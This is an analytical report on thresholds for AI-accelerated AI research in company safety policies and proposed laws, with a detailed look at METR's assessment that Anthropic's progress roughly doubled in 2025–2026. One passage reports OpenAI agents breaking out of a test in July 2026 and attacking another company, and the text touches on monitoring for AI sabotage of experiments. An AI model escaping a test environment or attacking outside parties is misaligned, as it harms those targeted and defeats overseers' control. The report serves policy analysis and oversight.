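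The example also shows a problem with labour uplift, which measures how much faster researchers would have to work without AI to get as much done as they do with it. With σ = 1, labour uplift is still 6.25, even though the researchers actually work only 2.8 times as fast, because it also includes the gain from better use of compute. With σ = 0.5, researchers without AI could not get as much done however fast they worked, so labour uplift has no finite value. A forecaster who takes labour uplift from a survey should therefore not add a separate allowance for better experiments, since the people surveyed may already have counted them.

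Each of these savings has limits. A company that has eliminated nearly all its bugs can't gain much more from debugging. Small experiments can also be misleading. For example, a team that tested the transformer only at small scale might have badly underrated it.

AI agents that do research also need compute to run. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If agents came to use a fifth of the compute that would otherwise go to experiments, a company with equal weights on labour and compute would need a labour uplift of 7.8 instead of 6.25 for the same speed-up.

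## Speed-up thresholds in company policies and proposed laws

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety policy with a threshold for how much AI speeds up AI research. All three thresholds are based on overall progress, which depends on training compute as well as software, so none is the same as a threshold of software progress at 2.5 times the old rate. The thresholds also differ widely in how much faster progress has to become.

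### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company crosses its threshold for automated research if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress.

Anthropic counts an acceleration as dramatic if it observes or expects "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". Progress has to be twice as fast as both "the rate we'd expect" and "the fastest rate of extended progress we've observed", in each case "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D". "Extended" means over at least three model generations. It also has to be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering" rather than to, for example, extra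 staff or chips. The trend must also seem "likely to lead to even greater acceleration".

Anthropic gives an example in which compute and software efficiency each normally grow 3-fold a year, so effective compute grows 9-fold. At double that rate, effective compute would grow 9 × 9 = 81-fold in a year. If compute still grows 3-fold, software has to improve three times as fast as before. If software normally supplies two thirds of progress, instead of half as in this example, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Anthropic's threshold of twice the normal rate of overall progress is therefore close to a 2.5-times threshold for software alone.

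### How Anthropic's wording changed

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in October 2024. In March 2025 it split the threshold into two levels. The lower level was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and the higher was the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling".

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) quantified the higher level. It would be reached if the effective training compute of the world's most capable model grew as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic estimated that in that period training compute had grown 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms had added 2.8-fold, and improvements made after the main training run had added 3-fold. Multiplied together, these make about 35-fold a year, so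 the threshold of two years' growth in one was roughly 1,000-fold. Against the 35-fold baseline, the 81-fold gain in Anthropic's newer example would be a speed-up of only 1.2.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* described a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is much easier than doubling progress. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant progress. The April version also replaced the 2018–2024 baseline with the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Anthropic introduced the comparison with the fastest past rate in July.

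That July addition matters when progress would otherwise be slowing down. Suppose chips become scarce and good ideas harder to find, so that Anthropic's progress without AI would fall to half its old rate, and AI then doubles it back to the old rate. This would meet the April speed test but not the July one, which would require AI to make progress four times as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic explains that a steady overall pace might be expected to stay steady, whereas the threshold should mark the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement. This is a good reason if the threshold is meant to predict a takeoff. But a company in this position would depend on AI for half its progress, and the July wording would trigger no warning of that.

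Comparing progress with the fastest past rate also solves a problem with reasoning models, which could take a company past twice the older rate without much help from AI. If Anthropic uses the reasoning period as its baseline, its models have to double that faster rate. But the revision also made the threshold harder to cross, and a month later Anthropic said publicly that it had not crossed it. Outsiders now dispute whether it has.

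### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its impact equals "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this by either "a superhuman research-scientist agent" or a sustained speed-up. The speed-up must produce "a generational model improvement", such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", and do so "sustainably for several months".

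OpenAI gives a new generation in four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies that a generation took 20 weeks in 2024. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve 7 times as fast as before to make overall progress five times as fast, assuming software normally supplies two thirds of progress. If software normally supplies half, it must improve 9 times as fast.

This leaves a large gap between High and Critical. If an assistant is worth as much as another researcher, reaching High is like doubling the research staff. Forethought's figures for adding researchers imply that this would make software progress only about 1.2 times as fast. A company's software progress could then speed up to well past 2.5 times without meeting OpenAI's speed test for Critical.

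Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, sets a threshold at which a model has helped to speed up AI development and AI progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate, but it gives no number for the speed-up. A separate threshold covers a model that could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost. The original framework, from May 2024, gave the more specific example of a model that could make algorithmic progress three times as fast, which is very close to the kind of software threshold that forecasters use.

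| Threshold | Quantity | Baseline | Ratio | Duration | Required cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Overall AI capabilities | Expected rate without AI, and fastest past rate without much AI help | 2 | None for the speed-up; Anthropic may rely on a forecast | Plausibly AI, in substantial part |
| OpenAI (Critical), April 2025 | Time to build a new model generation | 2024 | 5 | Several months | The model |
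| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI progress | Historical rate | "Substantially" faster | None | Use of the model |

To see which threshold is reached first, suppose that compute and software each normally grow 3-fold a year, as in Anthropic's example, and that they grew at this rate in 2024 and never grew faster before AI helped. Suppose also that AI contributes nothing at the start and that the software speed-up factor then triples every year.

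| Month | Software speed-up | Overall speed-up | What the company reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.1 | 1.5 | Google DeepMind's threshold, if 1.5 times counts as "substantially" faster |
| 10 | 2.5 | 1.75 | A 2.5-times threshold for software |
| 12 | 3 | 2 | Anthropic's threshold |
| 24 | 9 | 5 | The speed in OpenAI's Critical threshold |
| 27 | 11.8 | 6.4 | OpenAI's Critical threshold, if three months counts as "several" |

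In the 15 months between Anthropic's threshold and OpenAI's, the company makes more progress than it would have made in four and a half years at the old rate. The order could change if a company used the other tests. OpenAI might recognise a superhuman research agent well before month 24, and Anthropic might forecast the doubling before month 12.

### Who decides, and what the company then does

At Anthropic, internal experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults about its safety policy. Both bodies must approve the report if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI would pose similar dangers anyway.

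For AI this advanced, Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research and test its models' behaviour systematically. It plans to keep complete logs of critical AI development and have AI systems check them for threats. It also plans to get better at finding weaknesses in its own safeguards, and to publish Risk Reports that at least one outside party reviews. It calls the goals in its safety roadmap public goals, not hard commitments.

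Anthropic promises to delay development in only two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have contained the risk, it will wait until its own protections are as good as theirs. It makes no such promise for a close race with a careless competitor, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

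Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy were stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. In May 2025, Anthropic still said that a dramatic acceleration would require, at a minimum, security good enough to stop state-level attackers from stealing the model. It also promised to act as though a model had crossed a threshold if it could not show otherwise.

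In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that a model could replace an entry-level researcher, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Under the earlier wording, that kind of uncertainty would trigger the safeguards. Under the current wording, Anthropic crosses the threshold only if it determines that it has, so uncertainty can delay the safeguards.

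At OpenAI, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can approve or reject. A board committee oversees the process. A model rated High requires stronger security. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. This promise is much stronger than Anthropic's, but it may take effect very late, because at five times the 2024 pace, a company that waits three months to see whether the speed-up lasts builds about three more generations of models.

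OpenAI could act earlier on self-improvement if it used the standard it has applied to hacking. In July 2026, its agents broke out of a test and attacked another company. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) that if this did not cross OpenAI's Critical threshold, the company had to explain how the threshold worked. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical for hacking, and OpenAI had concluded that it "cannot rule out" such abilities. If OpenAI treated self-improvement the same way, and its measurements were as uncertain as METR's, it could no longer rule out a fivefold speed-up once its best estimate reached about 3.4. In the scenario above, that happens in month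 19 instead of month 24.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework calls for a review of the safety case before the company releases a model that has reached one of these thresholds or uses it widely in-house. Internal councils review the response.

Anthropic's timetable also allows almost seven months to pass between a doubling of the rate of progress and the first Risk Report that covers it. A report can describe the company's models as they were 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months later. In those seven months, the company would make almost as much progress as it previously made in 14. Anthropic has to publish sooner if it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, but its 30-day deadline starts only at that determination. It addresses decisions made between reports by discussing in the next report whether they were reasonable.

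### Vague terms and self-assessment

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that a company with so much money at stake should not decide for itself whether it has crossed a threshold. The essay notes that OpenAI named outside evaluators for biological and hacking risks when it released GPT-5.5, but none for self-improvement. It also criticizes OpenAI for not defining a superhuman research scientist or the safeguards that would let development resume after a halt.

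"Generation" is vague too. A company could appear to speed up by releasing small upgrades often, or to slow down by saving its improvements for a big release. OpenAI could fix this by measuring how far o3 exceeded o1 on a fixed set of tests and counting every later gain of that size as a generation.

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim, even though METR had also seen nonpublic evidence. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time and the public mostly has to trust the company.

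An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, responds that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Anthropic adds that if one company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Anthropic also has practical reasons for avoiding precise rules. It found in 2024 that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance, and that fixed tests could miss new dangers or be too cautious. It says its threshold for automated research has "proven difficult to operationalize". For example, it noticed the problem of AI offsetting a slowdown only after it had written a more precise rule. But the flexibility that lets Anthropic correct a bad threshold also lets it move one that is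 inconvenient.

Companies could keep much of this flexibility without being the ones who judge whether they have crossed a threshold. An outside evaluator can decide whether a word like "substantially" applies and explain why, and a company can still propose a better definition. Independent evaluation seems easier to achieve than a precise definition, and it would probably do more to make the thresholds credible.

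### Proposals for public reporting

GovAI notes that company safety policies have already been a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But those laws don't necessarily require companies to report a speed-up. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* with Californian and European law in mind. The framework has risk tiers for hacking, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It has no separate tier for self-improvement, though loss of control may cover some of the same dangers.

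OpenAI has called for laws that would require companies to report indicators of AI's role in AI research. Anthropic began publishing some of these indicators voluntarily in September 2026 and argued that other companies could do the same. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, in August Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level request, with human oversight, in 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work. The figure was below 1 per cent in February.

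This indicator measures how quickly AI is taking over research tasks, but not how much faster progress has become. If one treats those tasks as fully automated, Davidson's formula implies that research initially goes between 1.35 and 2.5 times as fast, so the same published percentage could correspond to a wide range of speeds. Anthropic also acknowledges that companies have no standard method for such measurements and may end up using AI to evaluate AI's work.

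A reporting law would therefore work better if it also covered the rate of progress, the baseline, and the growth in staff and experiment compute. Companies may object that this would help their competitors. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defending the redactions in METR's November report. He said the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. This is a stronger argument for withholding the causes than for withholding the speed, and METR's report did give an estimate of the speed-up while leaving out much of the explanation. McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stands against its policy.

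### Proposals to limit the pace

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed stronger legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control.

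The waiting period would slow the feedback loop. If a company took 20 weeks to build each generation and started on the next one immediately, the new model could help only with the last 50 to 80 days of that work, and people and older models would do the rest. However fast training became, a 60-day wait would allow at most six generations a year in which each model helped build the next, and a 90-day wait would allow at most four. OpenAI's Critical threshold describes a pace of 13 generations a year.

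The law's effect depends largely on how it defines "much stronger". A company could avoid the wait by building a series of models that are each only slightly better than the one before. The law could prevent this by comparing each new model with the most recent one that had completed the waiting period.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the United States Congress with one Republican backer, would go further by letting the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. As Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm their models cause to others through unintended actions.

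A limit on growth has an important advantage over the company thresholds, because the government would only have to measure how fast capabilities were growing, not work out how fast progress would have been without AI. But growth is hard to measure over short periods. If a company's models normally gain 16 ECI points a year and the limit is twice that, a company at the limit would gain 8 points in three months instead of the usual 4. A single model's score can be uncertain by 3 points in either direction, so a regulator could easily confuse a company at the limit with one moving at normal speed. Evaluators inside the companies could reduce this problem by testing more models, including ones the public never sees.

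Most of the draft's measures would also not take effect until 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in month 12 of the earlier scenario, when the company reaches Anthropic's threshold, those measures would take effect in month 30. By then the company would have been past OpenAI's Critical threshold for three months, and its overall progress would be about eight times as fast as at the start of the scenario.

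## The test case: Anthropic's rate of progress in 2025 and 2026

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Five days earlier, METR had published the results of an eleven-week investigation into how fast the company was improving its models and how much AI contributed. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Outsiders can check only some of the evidence for this conclusion, and that evidence could have other explanations.

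### What METR examined

METR's staff worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic didn't pay for the work, but it provided free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. METR relies on donations and also evaluates models for OpenAI and other companies, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

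METR saw Anthropic's benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents. It also saw how much more efficient pretraining and reinforcement learning had become, and which staff the company credited with which gains. It interviewed about fifteen key staff. According to the summary Mowshowitz quotes, the interviews did not cover particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases.

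The data covered three recent models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express reports that METR knew them as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that Anthropic finished training them in July, August–September and September–October. Mowshowitz thinks their scores rule out the possibility that Anthropic's progress jumped once, when Mythos appeared in April, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Data from public models alone would have left that possibility open.

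### How much faster

METR's main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of ECI. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) quotes METR's simpler summary that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025. METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with other benchmarks and with some models left out, and 80,000 Hours reports that almost every version still gave a speed-up of around two.

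METR's overall judgement is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the confidence interval because it also reflects doubts that a statistical calculation can't capture. According to Brinsa, most of the staff who worked on the assessment held this view, but some disagreed.

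Some of those doubts concern the baseline. According to Infobae, METR thinks Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later speed-up. If the normal rate were 20 per cent higher than the measured one, for example, a speed-up of 1.9 would fall to 1.6.

The index covers work that is easy to grade, and messier work may not have sped up as much. But benchmarks can also miss progress. METR notes that the improvement in models' mathematics scores has not sped up much, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

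### What Anthropic's staff reported

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. They had reported half that for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. In April, when the first Mythos model came out, the figure was about 4 times.

METR considered the polls very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and a gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Staff may also have considered only the tasks where AI helps them most. In METR's May survey of AI users, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

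The polls can be compared with the benchmark scores by converting labour uplift into overall progress. With equal weights for labour and experiment compute, a true labour uplift of 12 would at first make software progress about 3.5 times as fast. If software normally supplies two thirds of progress, overall progress would be 2.6 times as fast. That is near the top of the interval for AECI, though a lower figure would be unsurprising after months in which the easier ideas were used up. The polls are therefore compatible with METR's conclusion, but they would also fit a much larger speed-up, so they do little to narrow the range.

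### What it takes to say that AI was the cause

Anthropic's progress sped up while its staff were using more AI, but other things were changing too, including growth in staff and computing power. Measuring AI's contribution requires an estimate of how fast Anthropic would have progressed over the same year with the same growth in both but without AI.

Anthropic could get the best estimate from an experiment that took AI tools away from randomly chosen teams for a few months and measured how much less they achieved. Even this would understate AI's effect, because teams without AI would still benefit from code and ideas that other teams had produced with it. A company in a close race is also unlikely to slow down part of its research to measure this.

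METR instead asked whether each of the other possible causes could explain both the start of the speed-up and how long it had lasted. It set most of them aside and attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, a figure it calls substantially uncertain. This method works only if METR thought of all the important causes and knew how large their effects were.

### Computing power

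METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic used more compute each year, but it had also done so during the old trend.

A single large training run could still distort the result. According to 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Toby Ord points out that Mythos came from a much bigger run than earlier models and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for this jump, Ord finds that progress became only about 1.4 times as fast. His explanation fits leaked information, cited in *Over eight months of progress in two*, that Mythos belongs to a new class of models larger than Anthropic's Opus models.

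A rough calculation gives a similar result. Anthropic estimated that its models had earlier been gaining 13.6 points a year, and that the first Mythos model was 5.8 points above that trend. At 1.9 times the earlier rate, its models would gain about 26 points in a year. If 5.8 of those points came from a one-off jump, the remaining 20 would be about 1.5 times the earlier yearly gain.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos. The trend line still became 1.63 times as steep, or 1.69 times if the faster trend began ten weeks after the first Mythos model. So the jump may explain a good part of the measured speed-up, but probably not all of it. METR's confidence about compute doesn't exclude a jump either, since dprkay notes that METR may have meant only that compute was not growing at a faster rate.

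Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores are the main evidence Anthropic allowed METR to publish, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR does say that the unpublished evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This is a reasonable answer to Ord, but readers have to trust METR's reading of evidence they can't see.

Extra compute can also speed up research by allowing more experiments. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic's purchases of short-term compute pushed it from a profit in the second quarter of 2026 to a loss in the third. Anthropic may have needed much of this compute to serve customers, and the purchases came too late to explain a speed-up that began in 2025. But the compute could have helped with the newest models, and someone who ignored it might credit AI with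 progress that came from the extra compute.

### Hiring, data and a research breakthrough

METR thinks a hiring spree, a large amount of new data or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up, but that none of them explains why it has lasted.

This is easiest to accept for hiring. On Forethought's figures, a company would need about 21 times as many researchers to make software progress 2.5 times as fast, but dprkay guesses that the number of researchers improving models at AI companies grows only 1.5- to 2-fold a year. Still, by dprkay's count, two of the eleven Anthropic researchers METR quotes named hiring as the biggest cause or one of the two biggest. A few exceptional researchers may matter more than you would expect from headcount alone.

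New data can raise a model's scores, but the gain levels off once Anthropic has used the data. For data to double the rate of progress for a year, Anthropic would have to keep finding better sources of data or better ways to produce it.

A research breakthrough is harder to rule out as the explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the best ECI scores also started rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Almost all of that acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor, but only in late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, and Anthropic may simply have learned to do large-scale reasoning training about a year after OpenAI did.

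If so, the speed-up could last without help from AI. OpenAI's scores kept rising at their new, faster rate after 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be a likely cause. So a year of faster progress at Anthropic is weaker evidence for AI's role than it first seems. The explanation would also fit METR's lower estimate of 1.4 when it included models from all developers, since OpenAI's scores had already started rising faster.

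Reasoning training comes after pretraining, so it can't explain a speed-up in pretraining. METR had data on the efficiency of both, so it could judge this explanation much better than outsiders could.

### The evidence for AI's role

The timing is some evidence that AI contributed to the acceleration. According to 80,000 Hours, the acceleration seems to begin in October 2025, around the time Claude became good enough to write code by itself for hours. Several researchers also told METR that AI had greatly sped up their area. One credited AI with promising discoveries made "entirely because people can spam 10 ideas at Claude". METR heard that AI helps mostly as an assistant, but shows early signs of contributing more independently in several parts of training.

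But October 2025 is too early for AI to have caused much of the first part of the speed-up. Researchers have to learn how to use a new model, and the methods they develop with its help go into models that take months to train. METR agrees that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic was fairly confident that other causes had produced the 2025 speed-up, though it believed AI had since become a key reason the faster pace has continued.

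In METR's explanation, other causes first raised the pace of progress, and AI then replaced them. For the pace to stay at twice the old rate throughout, AI's contribution would have had to grow about as fast as the others faded, which is possible but would be something of a coincidence. dprkay suggests instead that progress was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently. This fits a growing contribution from AI better, and the scores are too noisy to rule it out.

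The public evidence makes it likely that AI now contributes substantially. It doesn't show whether the share is 80 per cent or 40.

### What a share of 80 per cent means

METR's 80 per cent is AI's share of the acceleration, not of Anthropic's total progress. If the rate of progress has risen from 1 to 2, AI supplies 0.8 of the increase and other causes supply 0.2. Without AI, the rate would be 1.2, so AI makes Anthropic's progress 2 ÷ 1.2 = 1.67 times as fast as it would otherwise be. AI accounts for 0.8 of the current rate of 2, or 40 per cent.

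| Progress compared with the old rate | AI's share of the acceleration | Progress without AI, compared with the old rate | How many times as fast AI makes progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 80% | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 40% | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 100% | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 80% | 1.4 | 2.1 |

By METR's best estimates, then, Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, but AI caused only part of the acceleration. AI would have doubled the speed by itself only if it had caused all of the acceleration, or if the acceleration were larger than METR estimates.

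AI's true effect could be greater than this for two reasons. First, Anthropic's staff already used some AI between March 2024 and October 2025. If AI made progress 1.1 times as fast in that period, then twice the period's rate is 2.2 times what the rate would have been without AI. Second, ideas may have become harder to find during a year of rapid progress, so without AI, Anthropic's pace might have fallen below the old rate instead of rising to 1.2 times that rate.

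### What outsiders can't check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public. Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR. METR could disclose the redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

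The faster rise in benchmark scores is the easiest part to check. nostalgebraist says it is visible in the ordinary ECI, without Anthropic's internal version or unreleased models. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced. But both used scores that could have risen for many reasons.

Outsiders can't check the cause in the same way, because Anthropic removed most of METR's reasoning for the 80 per cent. It also removed its forecasts for future models and METR's analysis of what might slow further progress. One Anthropic researcher told METR that they preferred an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted that explanation, so the public can't judge whether the researcher is right.

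Reading the full report might not settle the matter, since researchers at both METR and Anthropic are unsure how to combine the redacted evidence. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should ask for it anyway. More readers with different assumptions could at least check whether METR's conclusion depends on how it weighs the evidence.

### Has Anthropic met its own threshold?

METR had already criticized Anthropic's February 2026 report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic's evidence included an internal survey, in which it counted missing answers as negative. METR thought the survey had too few people and too few answer options, and that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it fully. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed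 only because later evidence, including its own tests, showed that the model couldn't do research in key areas. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also points out that much of Anthropic's evidence was not public.

In the August report, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research, but it was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further improvement, according to Benzinga (2026). In the private version, its central estimate of the speed-up was just below a factor of 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

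METR, whose own calculation gave 1.97, said that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration" and that the models of 15 July could plausibly have crossed the threshold already. But *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. The dispute about July was therefore mainly about how much doubt Anthropic should have admitted in public.

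Anthropic's position then changed quickly in documents for its stock-market listing. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold.

METR published its assessment three days later. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied the same day that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it was hard to say exactly how much. He said Anthropic's own analysis would follow "in the coming weeks", along with new steps to strengthen safety and security.

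On 6 November, Cotra went further than either organisation and judged that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Cotra argued that METR had found both the doubling and the plausible link to AI that Anthropic's policy requires.

Four days later, Anthropic told investors that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before, in the technical report for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to rely on a forecast.

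Anthropic and Cotra therefore agree that the threshold applies but disagree about whether the doubling has already happened. METR's figures are consistent with both views. The policy requires progress to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without AI, as well as twice the fastest earlier rate. If Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old rate without AI, it has to reach 2.4 times the old rate to meet the stricter condition. METR's best estimate of 2 is below that, but 2.4 is well within METR's range. If nostalgebraist is right about reasoning training, the present pace may be normal progress, and Anthropic could be much further from the threshold.

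Acting on a forecast makes sense, because benchmark scores reflect research finished months ago. But it leaves outsiders with even less to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how fast it expected progress to become, or when. Zinner, writing on 12 November, found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. McCandlish's promised analysis had not yet appeared, and Anthropic told investors only that it was "evaluating the implications".

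### Would the data meet a threshold of 2.5 for software?

METR measured overall progress. If training compute kept growing at its old rate, as METR's finding suggests, then software progress sped up more than overall progress did. How much more depends on the share of progress that usually comes from software.

| Basis | Overall speed-up | Software speed-up if software normally supplies two thirds of progress | Software speed-up if it normally supplies half |
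|---|---|---|---|
| METR's low figure | 1.3 | 1.45 | 1.6 |
| Ord's reading of the scores | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| dprkay's line with a jump at Mythos | 1.63 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| METR's estimate from AECI | 1.9 | 2.35 | 2.8 |
| METR's overall judgement | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| METR's high figure | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's software is improving at least 2.5 times as fast as before. The benchmark result alone puts the rate slightly below or slightly above the threshold, and allowing for the Mythos jump puts it below. The faster pace has also lasted about a year, which is long enough for a rule that averages progress over six or even twelve months, if the pace was steady.

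Whether this counts depends mostly on what the threshold requires of AI. METR's best estimates meet a threshold that only requires AI to be the main cause of the speed-up, but not one that requires AI itself to make software progress 2.5 times as fast. If software progress is 2.5 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, then without AI it would still be 1.3 times as fast, so AI multiplies the rate by 2.5 ÷ 1.3 = 1.9. Using the larger software speed-up of 3 raises this only to 2.1.

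Software progress would have to reach 4 times the old rate for AI to supply the full factor of 2.5 while its share stayed at 80 per cent. Without AI, software progress would be 1.6 times as fast as before, and 4 ÷ 1.6 is 2.5. Overall progress would be 3 times as fast if software normally supplies two thirds of it, the top of METR's range, or 2.5 times as fast if software supplies half.

If a threshold counts as crossed when the best estimate reaches it, it is reasonable to say that Anthropic crossed the looser version by October 2026. Anthropic probably hasn't crossed the stricter version, which requires AI to supply the whole speed-up, but the evidence can't rule that out.

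Anthropic could calculate more directly how much faster its software was improving, using the data on past algorithmic efficiency gains that it showed METR. It would not need benchmark scores or a guess at software's usual share of progress. It could publish only the resulting ratio and the dates compared, without revealing the methods that produced the gains.

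## Evidence from other companies, surveys and trials

METR's finding of a doubled pace applies only to Anthropic. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own measurements in the autumn of 2026, and their results look much closer to the old trend. Researchers have also used trials and surveys to estimate how much AI helps the people who work with it. Most of these studies cover software developers, and inferring a company's rate of software progress from how much AI helps its developers takes several uncertain steps.

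### Which indicators bear most directly on the threshold

OpenAI's November report groups its measurements into the inputs to research, the process that turns them into better models, and the outputs, which are the models themselves. A speed-up threshold concerns outputs. Spending on coding agents is an input, and it can rise tenfold while models improve no faster. The number of tasks that agents finish is evidence about the process, which falls between inputs and outputs.

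*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics that companies could track. Four concern only human oversight, such as how often a company's monitoring would catch an AI system that sabotaged an experiment. The table combines several of the others with figures that companies already publish, with the most direct evidence first.

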